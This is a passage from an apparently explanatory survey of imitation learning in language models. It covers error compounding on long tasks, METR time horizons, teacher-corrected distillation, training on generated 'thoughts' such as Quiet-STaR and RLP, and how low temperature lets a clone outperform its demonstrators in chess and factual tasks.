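Another method, the ρ-estimator, avoids the problem. It compares the probabilities that pairs of models give to whole texts, and limits how much any one text can affect the result. C then stays constant however long the texts are. The method is impractical for large networks because it has to search for the model that does best in its worst comparison with another model.

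Rohatgi and colleagues also showed that the difficulty isn't limited to log loss: for any method that adds up a separate loss for each token, there are problems where C grows at least in proportion to H. But their proof uses a case where the best model's distance from the authors is only 2^(−H), which is too small to notice, and where each position has its own parameters. It remains open whether the barrier holds for larger errors. They also found that, under a standard assumption from cryptography, no efficient method of any kind can do much better for a simplified class of language models. With a vocabulary of two tokens, developers can reduce C to about H/K for any fixed K by using more computing power.

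According to these results, errors grow because the model cannot exactly represent what authors do. A larger network should represent it more accurately, so errors would grow more slowly in practice even if C stays the same.

### Long tasks in practice

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can carry out a long series of simple steps. They gave each model a list that paired words with numbers. In every turn the model received some of the words, looked up their numbers and added these to a running total. The task needed no planning or outside knowledge, so the experiment isolated this ability.

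Accuracy per step fell as the task went on, even for models that made almost no mistakes in the first turn. To find out why, the researchers edited the record of earlier turns to contain a chosen share of wrong answers. The more errors a model's earlier turns contained, the more it made in the next one, and this happened with larger models too. Models that reasoned at length before each answer did not show this effect, which agrees with Tsui's finding that reasoning models correct errors in their own turns much more often.

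The result counts against a constant e, since mistakes made further mistakes more likely. The same paper also gives a reason for optimism about length. An improvement that looks negligible on a single-step test can multiply the length of task a model can finish. If errors do occur at a constant rate, a model with 99 percent accuracy per step has an even chance of completing 69 steps without a mistake, and one with 99.9 percent accuracy has the same chance of completing 693.

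The research organisation METR estimates a model's 50 percent time horizon, which is the time a skilled person needs for a task that the model completes in half of its attempts. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) put this at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. In May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gave at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

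METR considers time horizons above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks, and a correction in March 2026 lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20 percent. The horizon is measured in human working time, not tokens, and a 50 percent success rate is too low for many uses. Still, models that write one token at a time now complete tasks more than 200 times as long as GPT-4 could. This is hard to reconcile with LeCun's view that only a redesign would help, although it is consistent with his remark that training can reduce e. All these models had post-training, so the trend doesn't show what cloning alone can do.

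Each model's success rate may still decline exponentially as tasks get longer. The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, found that a constant hazard explained METR's earlier results on research and engineering tasks well. A constant hazard means that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute that a person would need for the task. Every agent therefore has a half-life, the task length at which its success rate is 50 percent. The table shows what a half-life of 16 hours would imply.

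| Success rate required | Longest task, in human working time |
|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours |
| 80% | 5.2 hours |
| 90% | 2.4 hours |
| 99% | 14 minutes |
| 99.9% | 1.4 minutes |

Ord suggested that longer tasks contain more subtasks, and that failing any one of them means failing the whole task. This is LeCun's formula with subtasks in place of tokens, and it allows any amount of recovery within a subtask. But the fit doesn't establish the cause, since longer tasks may also be harder in other ways. Ord also left open whether the pattern holds outside METR's tasks.

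### Training on the model's own mistakes

Authors are not available to correct a model's drafts, so developers have to get corrections from a reward, a comparison with the authors' finished texts, or a stronger model. In each case, the model trains on its own output.

When reinforcement learning rewards a successful attempt, it also rewards any repair the model made along the way. In the earlier example, this would raise the 0.1 chance of returning to the right path and lower the 0.001 chance of leaving it.

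The reward is a single number for a whole attempt, which makes learning slow when attempts are long. A model that follows LeCun's formula with e = 0.001 would succeed at a 10,000-token task about once in 22,000 attempts, and the reward for a failed attempt would not show where the error occurred. This kind of training therefore works best on tasks that the model can already sometimes do. Researchers have disputed since 2024 whether such training adds abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable.

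Inverse reinforcement learning gets its reward from the demonstrations. One program learns a score that separates the authors' texts from the model's, while the model trains on its own output to raise that score. The authors need not comment on what the model writes. According to Rohatgi and colleagues, these methods require either a learner that can act in its environment or knowledge of how the environment responds. In writing, the response is always known. Foster and colleagues cite proofs that such access can improve a learner's dependence on the horizon.

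On-policy distillation replaces the human author with a stronger model, called the teacher. The student model writes a text, and the teacher gives its probabilities for the next token at each position. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. This is close to DAgger, but the teacher labels each draft in one pass, whereas labelling all the drafts would have taken human authors thousands of hours. The teacher's probabilities are still imperfect on text unlike anything in its training data.

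Companies usually don't release the probabilities of their best models, so outsiders can collect only text. Ishmam and Marino (2026), in *Teaching Agents in Their Own Style*, developed a method for that situation, called WebKD, and used it to train small models to carry out tasks on websites:

1. The student learns by behavioural cloning from the teacher's successful runs.
2. The student attempts the training tasks, and the researchers keep its failures.
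3. The teacher reads each failed run and finds the earliest step that set it on course to fail.
4. From that step on, the teacher rewrites the student's reasoning, notes and actions, and the student trains on the corrected steps.

In one example, an agent has to buy several products and send the confirmation codes to the user. After the first purchase, the student's note to itself mentions only that it is clicking the search box, while the teacher's version includes the code. DAgger would correct only the click and leave the notes that guide the later steps unchanged. In another existing method, the teacher takes over after the mistake and finishes the task, but then the teacher, not the student, reaches the situations in the rest of the run.

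Ishmam and Marino found that the student's perplexity on the teacher's corrections was several times as high as on its own text, and up to ten times as high for the reasoning. The tokens of the corrected action made up only a few percent of the training loss, so ordinary training would mostly have taught the student to imitate the teacher's style. WebKD therefore has the teacher write in the student's style, gives more weight to reasoning that makes the corrected action more predictable, and penalises other changes to the student's way of reasoning.

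On TimeWarp, a test in which websites appear in designs from different periods, students trained with WebKD scored 5.5 to 10.7 percentage points higher than students trained by behavioural cloning, by rewards for finished tasks or by other forms of teacher editing. The improvement carried over to unfamiliar versions of the sites and to the live web. Some of the other methods also corrected the student's own failures, so part of the gain must come from how WebKD handles style.

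A method like this needs a teacher that is better than the student, and the developers of the strongest model don't have one. They can instead train the model on its own successful attempts, or on corrections it writes after seeing the right answer. Ishmam and Marino rejected such self-training for their small student models because those models mostly lacked the ability it requires.

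## Recovering the thinking that authors leave off the page, from 2024

A published proof may introduce the right substitution in its second line and leave out the week of failed attempts it may have taken the mathematician to find it. As in Yudkowsky's example of the rap battle, a model has to predict the substitution straight after the first line, with only a fixed number of processing layers for each token. A clone of finished proofs therefore learns to produce steps immediately that their authors took much longer to find.

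Since 2024, researchers have tried to fill in the steps that authors leave out by generating text, usually called a thought, that leads up to the author's words or explains them. *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts* (Ruan, Band and colleagues, 2025) describes web text as the compressed result of a long thought process. These methods can supply missing reasoning, such as working out the product of two numbers, but not missing facts, such as a chemist's measurement.

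### A product with and without its steps

Let *c* be the text so far, *x* the next stretch of text and *z* a thought that could come between them. The probability of *x* is a sum over all possible thoughts:

p(x | c) = Σ p(z | c) p(x | c, z).

Each term is the probability of having a certain thought multiplied by the probability of writing *x* after it. Zelikman, Harik and colleagues (2024) point out in *Quiet-STaR* that an ideal predictor would gain nothing from their method's extra step because it would already give *x* the right probability. Real networks can gain because a thought divides one hard prediction into several easier ones.

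Suppose a page contains "47 × 86 = 4,042". A small model can narrow the answer to the 20 numbers between 3,950 and 4,150 that end in 2. If it considers them equally likely, its loss on the answer is log₂ 20, or 4.32 bits. Now suppose the model first writes out 47 × 80 (3,760) and 47 × 6 (282), and gets both right 95 percent of the time. When it does, it gives 4,042 a probability of 99 percent. When it makes a mistake, it gives 4,042 a probability of 1 percent.

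| What comes before the answer | Probability of 4,042 | Log loss in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Only "47 × 86 =" | 5% | 4.32 |
| The correct steps | 99% | 0.01 |
| Steps with a mistake | 1% | 6.64 |
| The model's own thoughts, using the sum | 94.1% | 0.09 |

The model has to find its own steps because the author didn't print the correct ones, which ordinary training would have taught it to use.

Training methods can't add up every possible thought, so they sample a few. In the example, the average loss after one sampled thought is 0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 6.64, or about 0.35 bits. This average is never lower than the loss for the whole sum, which here is 0.09 bits. Training that reduces the average therefore reduces an upper limit on the true loss.

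### Thinking before each prediction

Quiet-STaR grew out of STaR, a 2022 method that trained a model on its own reasoning whenever that reasoning led to the right answer to a question. Zelikman and colleagues replaced the questions with ordinary web text:

1. After each token of a passage, the model generates several short thoughts without seeing what the author wrote next.
2. A small added network decides how to weight the prediction made after the thought against the prediction made without it.
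3. Each thought earns a reward equal to the log-probability it gives to the author's next few tokens, minus the average for all the thoughts at that position. Training makes the above-average thoughts more likely.

The ordinary next-token loss remains part of the training. Zelikman and colleagues trained Mistral 7B, a base model with 7 billion parameters, on OpenWebMath, a collection of technical web pages. Without any training on the test tasks, the model's accuracy rose from 5.9 to 10.9 percent on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and from 36.3 to 47.2 percent on a test of common sense. Training on more general web text gave smaller gains, to 8.1 and 42.6 percent.

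Thinking hardly improved the prediction of an average token. Most of the gains came on difficult tokens, such as the name of the theorem that a proof uses next. The method generates many extra tokens for every token of text, which is a lot of computation for a small improvement. *Fast Quiet-STaR* (2025) tries to remove this extra computation after training, through a series of stages that ends by returning the model to ordinary prediction without thoughts.

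Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Pre-Training*, used a simpler reward. The model writes a long thought, then predicts the next token, and the reward is 1 if the prediction matches the author's text and 0 otherwise. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model, already trained to reason, on 4,428 competition maths problems with their solutions. A smaller model first picked out the tokens that were hard to predict, and the main model made eight attempts at each.

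On the hardest group of tokens in new problems, accuracy rose from 20.4 percent with ordinary prediction to 23.8 percent with trained thinking, about the same as a model more than twice the size. Before this training, thinking before predicting had reduced accuracy to 1.4 percent. Being able to solve maths problems step by step evidently didn't enable the model to predict the next token by reasoning.

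NVIDIA's method, RLP, gives partial credit. Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, reward a thought by how much it raises the log-probability of the author's next token:

reward = log p(w | c, z) − log p̄(w | c),

where *w* is the token and p̄ is a slowly updated copy of the model that predicts without a thought. In the multiplication example, a correct thought earns log₂(0.99/0.05), or 4.3 bits, and a mistaken one loses 2.3 bits. The expected reward equals the reduction in log loss compared with that copy. RLP has no separate next-token loss, and its updates change only the probabilities of the thought's tokens.

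Hatamizadeh and colleagues applied RLP to Qwen3-1.7B, a small base model, on a billion tokens of papers, textbooks and web pages. They rewarded thoughts at only one random position per document, because training on each position requires generating many long thoughts. RLP raised the average score on a set of maths and science tests from 30.3 to 36.0 percent, while ordinary training on the same text raised it to 30.9 percent. After identical post-training, the scores were 42.5 percent with RLP and 39.9 percent with ordinary training.

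A model with 12 billion parameters improved much more at first, from 42.8 to 61.3 percent, but after post-training it led the version without RLP by only 2.8 points. The model would therefore probably have made much of the initial gain through post-training anyway. On the science tests, the RLP model scored higher when each model gave its single most likely answer, but lower, at 64.8 percent versus 66.9, when the researchers averaged four sampled answers.

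### Explaining a text after reading it

In the other approach, a model writes the thoughts after seeing the text they led to. Ruan and colleagues divided web pages about maths into passages of about eight sentences. They gave GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, each passage with the text before it, and asked for the background knowledge and reasoning behind the passage. They then trained a model with 1.1 billion parameters on the pages and thoughts together, by ordinary next-token prediction. Putting the thought before its passage in half of the examples taught the model to use thoughts, and putting it after the passage in the other half taught the model to infer them.

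The small model could then replace GPT-4o-mini as the source of thoughts. For each passage, it generated four thoughts and gave each a weight:

weight = p(z | c) p(x | c, z) / q(z | c, x),

where q is the probability of writing the thought after seeing the passage. The program picked one of the four at random in proportion to the weights. The formula favours thoughts that are plausible beforehand and make the passage likely, and it corrects for hindsight. The thought "the answer must be 4,042" makes the next number almost certain, but it is much easier to write after seeing the answer than before, so its weight is low.

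Ruan and colleagues trained a new model on the selected thoughts and repeated the process. Accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, improved for three rounds, and for a fourth if they fine-tuned the models on the task. On GSM8K, accuracy without fine-tuning fell over the rounds, though it stayed above that of models trained on the raw text. The researchers suggested that training on so much mathematical text had weakened the model's understanding of everyday language.

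Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking Augmented Pre-training*, simplified this to a single step. They asked an existing reasoning model to simulate the thoughts of an expert analysing a document, and added the result to the end of the document. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model from scratch on 100 billion tokens of these documents and thoughts, with the ordinary next-token loss. It averaged 43.9 percent on five tests, compared with 26.2 percent for a model trained on the same number of tokens without thoughts. On GSM8K the scores were 50.1 and 19.2 percent.

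Because each thought comes after its document, it can't help the model predict that document. Any benefit must come from learning the analysis itself or applying it to later texts. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) instead uses a teacher model to select where to insert thoughts within the text. A thought can then help the model predict the author's next sentence, as in the work of Ruan and colleagues.

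### More thinking or more text

Generating thoughts takes a lot of computation, and a strong teacher adds knowledge that the student's own data lack. The table shows the most useful comparisons for judging whether ordinary training would do as well with the same advantages. Scores are comparable only within a row because the tests differ.

| Study | With thoughts | Comparison | Its score |
|---|---|---|---|
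| Ruan and colleagues | 25.4% | The same text, repeated | 5.7% |
| Ruan and colleagues | 25.4% | About 17 times as much different text | 11.2% |
| Ruan and colleagues | 25.4% | Paraphrases with reasoning, by the same teacher | 19.4% |
| Wang and colleagues | 43.9% | The same number of training tokens | 26.2% |
| Hatamizadeh and colleagues | 43.4% | 35 times as much text, for equal computation | 38.0% |

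In the third row, GPT-4o-mini's paraphrases raised the score from 5.7 to 19.4 percent, about 70 percent of the gain that its thoughts produced. Most of the improvement therefore came from having a capable teacher write out reasoning in some form. Keeping the thoughts separate from the author's text and pairing them with the right passages added the remaining 6 points.

The fourth comparison gives both models equal training but doesn't count the teacher's work in writing the thoughts, or the training that made the teacher good at reasoning. The tests also favoured the model with thoughts, since four of the five required written reasoning before the answer. On the fifth, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages, the model with thoughts had a smaller lead, scoring 75.0 percent against 66.5 percent.

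Hatamizadeh and colleagues provide the best evidence that thoughts are worth the computation they take. Their model generated its own thoughts, and their comparison includes that computation. The starting model scored 34.2 percent. Ordinary training on 6 billion tokens added 3.8 points, while RLP added 9.2 with 170 million tokens. But some of RLP's advantage on maths tests may come from the practice it gives a model in writing long chains of reasoning, rather than from a better understanding of the texts.

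Dong and colleagues compared their method with ordinary training on the same problems. The ordinary training reduced their model's score on a set of reasoning questions from 51.2 to 10.7 percent, so the comparison mainly shows that such training damages a model that has already learned to reason. Hatamizadeh and colleagues later compared Dong's method with RLP on their own small base model. When both methods used the same text, Dong's averaged 47.5 percent on maths and RLP averaged 49.6 percent. When both used the same amount of computation, Dong's averaged 36.7 percent and RLP averaged 46.0 percent.

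These experiments are small by commercial standards. Even Wang's 100 billion tokens are less than a hundredth of the 15 trillion that Meta used for Llama 3.1 8B, a model of the same size. Most of the texts were also about mathematics or other subjects where reasoning is especially useful, although RLP improved its small model using only general web pages.

### Whether the thoughts are the author's

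*Mining Hidden Thoughts from Texts* (2025) starts from the idea that every text results from its author's unstated thinking. The researchers used language models to simulate how an expert writing about science or law would recall background knowledge, make decisions and check steps, and then trained a 9-billion-parameter model on the results. This method simulates an expert's thinking rather than recovering what a particular author thought.

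The sum over thoughts explains why the text alone can't show how its author reached it. The person who wrote "47 × 86 = 4,042" may have added 3,760 and 282, subtracted 258 from 4,300, or used a calculator. All three methods produce the same text, so a model that always adds and one that always subtracts can have exactly the same loss, whichever method the author used.

Some of the rewarded thoughts are clearly not an author's. Dong and colleagues print one that their model produced while predicting a lesson on the length of vectors. It includes a list of words that commonly follow the phrase "we can go over some", a discussion of how teaching materials are usually organised, and the possibility that the next character is a space. The lesson's author was presumably thinking about vectors. The trained model also used words associated with hypotheses 162 percent more often than the original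 model did when solving problems. This looks like the reasoning of someone guessing a stranger's text, which is what the reward trains the model to do.

Quiet-STaR produced several kinds of thoughts. On a page about magnesium nitride, one thought was the start of the written-out chemical reaction, which helped the model predict that the next step was to heat the metal. A chemist might well have had the same thought. In a passage about proving that two sets are equal, the thought was "in some sense - to be the more difficult", just before the author called that part the trickiest for students. This thought is a rough draft of the next few words and doesn't explain why the author chose them. Dong and colleagues warn that rewarding helpful thoughts encourages models to put the target token in the thought.

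Hindsight brings a different danger, because a teacher model that has already seen the melting point a chemist reported can invent a convincing account of how someone measured it. A student model that trains on such accounts may learn to invent observations when it has none.

Researchers could test whether a method recovers an author's thinking by comparing the thoughts it generates with the author's drafts, notebooks or editing history. If the method works, those thoughts should match the author's abandoned attempts more closely than the abandoned attempts of another author who reached the same result. Higher test scores can't replace this comparison, because a model can learn mathematics as well from an invented explanation as from a true one. The comparison would be even harder with some newer methods, which don't put the extra thinking into words. According to the survey *The Latent Space*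 (2026), the language model Ouro does this thinking in repeated internal computations, and a method called LoopRPT adds rewards to such computations during pretraining.

### How much is still imitation

Training on thoughts written by a teacher model is still behavioural cloning, but with two demonstrators. The author writes the document, the teacher writes the thoughts, and the student learns to predict both. Wang's model without thoughts got through about three times as many documents in the same amount of training, so the teacher wrote roughly two thirds of the tokens in the data with thoughts.

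In Quiet-STaR and RLP, no one demonstrates the thoughts, so the reward can favour any sequence of words that makes the author's next tokens more likely, even one that no person would think. The target for the visible text, however, is still the authors' distribution. In the example of Australia's capital, the expected reward is highest for a thought that leads the model to assign Canberra a probability of 0.9 and Sydney 0.1, matching how often authors write each.

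Dong's reward changes the target too. A model that names Canberra with probability q is right, on average, with probability

0.9q + 0.1(1 − q) = 0.1 + 0.8q,

which is highest when q is 1. The best policy is always to write Canberra, so the method trains a model to give the authors' most common answer, as a temperature near zero would, instead of matching their proportions. The right answer still depends on what people wrote. Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, dropped that dependence by rewarding partly trained models for correct answers to maths questions, whether or not their solutions resembled anything an author had written.

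## Whether imitation sets a ceiling on ability, from 2024

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, worked out when a model trained to imitate people can be no better than they are, and tested this on chess. They call it "transcendence" when a model trained only to imitate scores higher than every demonstrator in its data. The argument for a ceiling is that a model trained only on weak players' games should play weak chess, because a strong move that none of them would make is a bad prediction. This worry was behind titotal's comparison of a chess-playing GPT with Stockfish.

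### Why a perfect clone scores the average

In their setting, k experts answer the same kinds of question. For each question in the data, one expert, picked at random with equal chances, supplies the answer. The learner has unlimited data and can represent any pattern, so training with log loss leads it to the average of the experts' probabilities:

p(y | x) = (1/k) Σ fᵢ(y | x),

where fᵢ(y | x) is the probability that expert *i* gives answer *y* to question *x*. An expected score is a sum of scores weighted by probabilities, so averaging the probabilities also averages the scores. If R is the expected score on a test, then

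R(clone) = (1/k) Σ R(fᵢ) ≤ the highest R(fᵢ).

A clone of three experts who get 50, 60 and 80 percent of the answers right gets 63 percent, their average. It can equal the best expert only if all of them are equally good. A larger network or more data would not help, because the proof assumes that the clone already imitates the experts perfectly.

The proof requires that the clone sample from its unaltered probabilities, at a temperature of 1, and that every expert be equally likely to answer every question. Real models often don't meet these conditions.

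### Lower temperature as a vote

Consider a single expert who knows the best of ten possible answers but, 40 percent of the time, picks one of the ten at random. A random pick is right one time in ten, so the expert is right

0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 64 percent of the time,

and gives each of the nine wrong answers 4 percent of the time. At temperature 1, the clone is also right 64 percent of the time. At a temperature near zero it always gives the likeliest answer, which is always the right one. The clone now beats its only demonstrator, although it has no information that the demonstrator lacked.

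The effect can be larger with several experts. Suppose five experts each know a different fifth of a subject and guess among ten options on the rest. Each scores 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1, or 28 percent. On any one question, one expert knows the answer and four guess, so in the mixture the right answer has a probability of 28 percent and each wrong answer has 8 percent. At a temperature near zero, the clone picks the most probable answer and so gets every question right.

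Zhang and colleagues compare this to a majority vote among the experts. The right answer wins if it gets more votes than any single wrong answer, even without a majority, so the method works best when mistakes are scattered. If 60 percent of authors share one mistake and the rest are right, the mistake wins, as it would if most authors thought Sydney was Australia's capital. The table shows how often a perfect clone is right in each case.

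| Temperature | One expert who guesses among ten options 40% of the time | 60% of authors share one mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | 40% |
| 0.75 | 82% | 37% |
| 0.5 | 97% | 31% |
| 0.25 | 99.99% | 16% |
| Near 0 | 100% | 0% |

### Chess learned from weak players

For the chess experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained three networks, each with 50 million parameters, on games from Lichess, a free chess site. The three used games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500 respectively. Each game was a string of characters giving the moves and the result, and the networks learned to predict the next character. They were not given a board, the rules or the players' ratings.

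Each model then played 300 games against Stockfish, 100 at each of three levels, and lost any game in which it failed to produce a legal move within five tries. At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500, though another passage in the paper gives a figure nearer 1450 for the 1000 model. At temperature 1, neither model showed this advantage over its training data, as the proof predicts. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not play above the level of its data at any temperature.

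To find out where the improvement came from, the researchers had Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after the moves that the model trained on the weakest players would make at different temperatures. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the average estimate only from 37.8 to 40.0 percent, but in some positions the gain was more than five points. The share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice rose from 22.6 to 29.6 percent. This fits the idea of a vote, because weak players make many reasonable moves and lose through occasional blunders. Different players blunder in different ways, so the most likely move is seldom a blunder.

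Zhang and colleagues suggest that the third model failed because its data were not diverse enough. A player rated 1000 may be much like a player rated 1500 who makes extra random errors, and a vote removes such errors. But players rated 1500 may share the same gaps in their understanding of the game, which a vote among them cannot fix. In positions that occurred often enough to compare, the players' choices did vary less as the rating limit rose. However, most positions after about the sixteenth move occur only once in the data, so the measurement mainly covers openings and some endgames.

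The limit could also come from the network. The two successful models peaked at about the level that the third failed to exceed. A small network that isn't given the board position may be unable to play much better than that, whatever its training data. Training larger networks on the same three sets of games would help distinguish between the explanations.

Zhang and colleagues also lowered the temperature of several language models on a reading test, and their answers improved. This shows that the models' errors were partly random, but the researchers did not compare the models with the people who wrote their training texts. They caution that removing errors does not show that a model can find solutions that no human expert could.

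A user can also ask for better play than the average. Zhang and colleagues point to Decision Transformer, an earlier method that trained a network on recorded games and their scores. When prompted with a high score, the network could do better than the best game in its data. The user in janus's story who asked how a super-smart AI would reply relied on something similar.

### Experts who write about what they know

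In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call the removal of scattered errors "skill denoising". They also describe "skill selection", in which a model takes each answer from the authors who know the subject, and "skill generalisation", in which it combines what different authors know.

Selection breaks the proof's second condition, since lawyers write more about law than cryptographers do. Say that a lawyer gets 90 percent of legal questions right and 50 percent of cryptographic ones, and that a cryptographer does the reverse. On a test with equal numbers of both, each scores 70 percent. If they wrote equally often about both subjects, a clone at temperature 1 would also score 70. If each devotes 80 percent of their writing to their own field, the clone scores

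0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 82 percent

in both fields and beats them both, without any change of temperature. It can also survive shared mistakes. Even if every wrong answer about law were the same one, it would have a probability of only 18 percent, and a low temperature would remove it. Abreu and colleagues proved that, with two experts, a clone at temperature 1 can outperform both only if the one who is better on a question also tends to be the one who writes about it.

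The researchers tested all three routes in an invented world, so that facts learned in earlier training could not help. They took the structure of a large collection of real facts, replaced the names with fictional ones, and gave each simulated expert a version containing errors. The experts produced paragraphs of simple sentences, and the researchers further trained a pretrained language model on them.

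In the denoising test, each expert knew 20 percent of the facts and had random false beliefs about the rest. A model trained on 100 such experts answered more than 80 percent of questions correctly at temperature 0. At temperature 1, its accuracy was close to the experts' own.

For selection, the researchers divided the facts into 5,000 areas and let each expert know only 1 or 10 percent of the whole. An expert who was right about a share *s* of an area included a fact from it with probability

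αs + (1 − α),

where α measures how closely experts keep to what they know. At α = 1, an expert who is right about a tenth of an area includes one in ten of its facts, and at α = 0.8 more than one in four. With many experts and α close to 1, the model's accuracy was nearly perfect, and it fell as α fell. The experiment covered only values between 0.8 and 1. People who write on internet forums may be far less careful to stay within their subject.

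Generalisation was much harder. One expert might know who founded a company and another might know where that founder was born, but neither could name the birthplace of the company's founder. Abreu and colleagues trained a billion-parameter model on single facts and on 80,000 two-step facts, each combining two facts known to the same expert. On questions that combined facts from two different experts, the model was right 34 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for a shortcut based on which names and relations tend to occur together. The model had learned almost all the single facts, so it was failing to combine them.

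Accuracy rose to 37 percent when the single facts appeared in more varied wording, and to over 60 percent when the model wrote out the intermediate name before answering. Once the model has written the founder's name, each half of the question depends on a fact that one of the experts knew, so the task requires selection instead of generalisation. A model that writes out its steps can therefore surpass its individual authors more easily than one that must answer immediately.

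Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that their taxonomy leaves out skill discovery. In all three tests, every correct answer followed from facts already in the data.

### Models that stop at a date

To test whether a model can make discoveries, researchers need a question whose answer they know but the training text does not contain. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

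Modern models can't take such a test fairly. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes a test of a model with 20 billion parameters on five scientific disputes, three historical and two constructed. When the model saw the real names, it picked the correct explanation, the one that reinterpreted the evidence, 87 percent of the time. With every name replaced, it was right 48 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50. It still recognised special relativity every time from its formula. Memory may not explain the whole difference, since accuracy also fell on the constructed disputes, from 83 to 25 percent, and replacing names removes meaning as well as historical clues. Each condition had only 60 trials.

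Some researchers therefore train models only on old text. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931. They also trained a "modern twin". According to talkie-lm's *talkie 13b*, the twin has the same design and used the same amount of computation.

In one test, Levine and colleagues looked at how well models trained on old text could program in Python, a programming language from the 1990s that the writers of that text had never seen. They showed the models a few short Python programs, then gave them new programming problems and 100 attempts at each. The models did far worse than those trained on web pages, but improved slowly as they got larger. All their correct programs were single lines or small changes to the examples. In one case, the prompt contained a function that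 encoded a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and the model wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. The researchers take this as a sign that the model had some grasp of inverse functions.

In another test, they measured how surprising nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events were to the model. Surprise rose for events after 1930, most sharply for those of the 1950s and 1960s, then levelled off. They have not reported any discovery by the model.

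Both success and failure would still be hard to interpret. Modern documents with wrong dates got into the corpus, and the model knows some details of the Second World War and the founding of the United Nations. Its conversational version also learned partly from the judgements of a modern Claude model, so only the base model suits a strict test. If the model failed to find general relativity, its size might be the reason, since nobody expects a modern model with 13 billion parameters to make such discoveries either. Much of the old text also contains scanning errors, which make training less efficient.

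Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, looked for smaller discoveries over a shorter gap. They trained existing open models to propose chemical formulas with given properties, and changes to DNA sequences to produce a given pattern of gene regulation. A proposal counted only if it exactly matched a test answer, and the test answers dated from after the models' knowledge cutoffs.

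The researchers varied the singleton rate, the share of training facts that appear exactly once, which Kalai and colleagues had used to predict false statements. A higher rate consistently led to more discoveries in both fields and for two families of models. As in Kalai's argument, a well-calibrated model gives more probability to statements absent from its training data when the rate is higher. Most of these statements are false, but in a field with regular structure some are plausible, and some of the plausible ones are true.

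If the plausible new statements that a model produces are true with average probability γ, then

discoveries / plausible false statements = γ / (1 − γ).

There is one false statement per discovery when γ is 0.5, and nine when γ is 0.1. Imitation can therefore produce truths that no author wrote down, but someone still has to make the material or test the DNA to find out which statements are true.

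### Imitation and experience

David Silver and Richard Sutton, leading reinforcement learning researchers, want AI systems to do that testing themselves. In their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, they argued that human data would soon stop driving progress in fields such as mathematics and science, because it can't contain new theorems and technologies that people don't yet understand. They said a system should instead learn mainly from the results of its own actions.

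Silver and Sutton illustrated the point with hypothetical models trained in the past. A system trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem by spirits, and one trained on reasoning from 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. People moved from each way of thinking to the next by making hypotheses and running experiments. They concluded that a system which only imitates human thought may inherit its mistaken assumptions and have no way to overturn them. As in the temperature example, the mistake is shared, but here by a whole civilisation.

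They extended the objection to rewards that come from human opinion. If a person scores an answer without anyone trying it out, the system can't learn a strategy that the person doesn't appreciate. A measured result, such as whether a proof passes a checker, doesn't impose this limit. Their main example was AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that began with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker.

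Sutton went further in a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that a language model learns to predict what a person would say, whereas an agent in the world needs to predict what will happen. He argued that without a goal, none of the model's actions is better than another. Patel replied that a system could start from imitation and then learn from experience. Sutton disagreed because he thought that something can count as prior knowledge only if there is a truth to check it against, and that next-token prediction offers none.

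In a later essay, Patel pointed out that AlphaGo, which started from human games of Go, and AlphaZero, which used none, both played better than any person. AlphaZero was stronger, but starting from imitation had not limited AlphaGo to human level. He treated imitation and reinforcement learning as complementary stages.

The two sides disagree more about starting points than about ceilings. Silver and Sutton's argument applies fully to a model that only imitates, and the results on denoising and selection weaken it only where human authors collectively already have the answer. But a system can't learn from experience how to succeed until it has succeeded at least once. A model trained on human proofs sometimes produces a valid proof that a proof checker can reward, while a program that typed random symbols almost never would.

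### Whether rewards add abilities or sharpen them

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) examined how much rewards can add to what a model learned by imitation. They compared base models with versions of the same models trained with rewards for correct answers. They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts.

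A hypothetical example shows why the number of attempts matters. A base model has a 2 percent chance of solving each problem in one attempt. Reward training raises that chance to 90 percent for half the problems and lowers it to zero for the rest.

| Attempts | Base model | After reward training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 45% |
| 10 | 18% | 50% |
| 35 | 51% | 50% |
| 256 | 99% | 50% |

The trained model is far more useful to anyone who wants one answer, yet the base model can solve nearly twice as many problems.

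Yue and colleagues found this pattern, in a milder form, in mathematics, programming and problems that include pictures. The trained models solved more problems when given only a few attempts, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters scored about 9 points higher than its trained version at 128 attempts. During one training run, success on the first attempt rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent, while the share of problems solved within 256 attempts fell.

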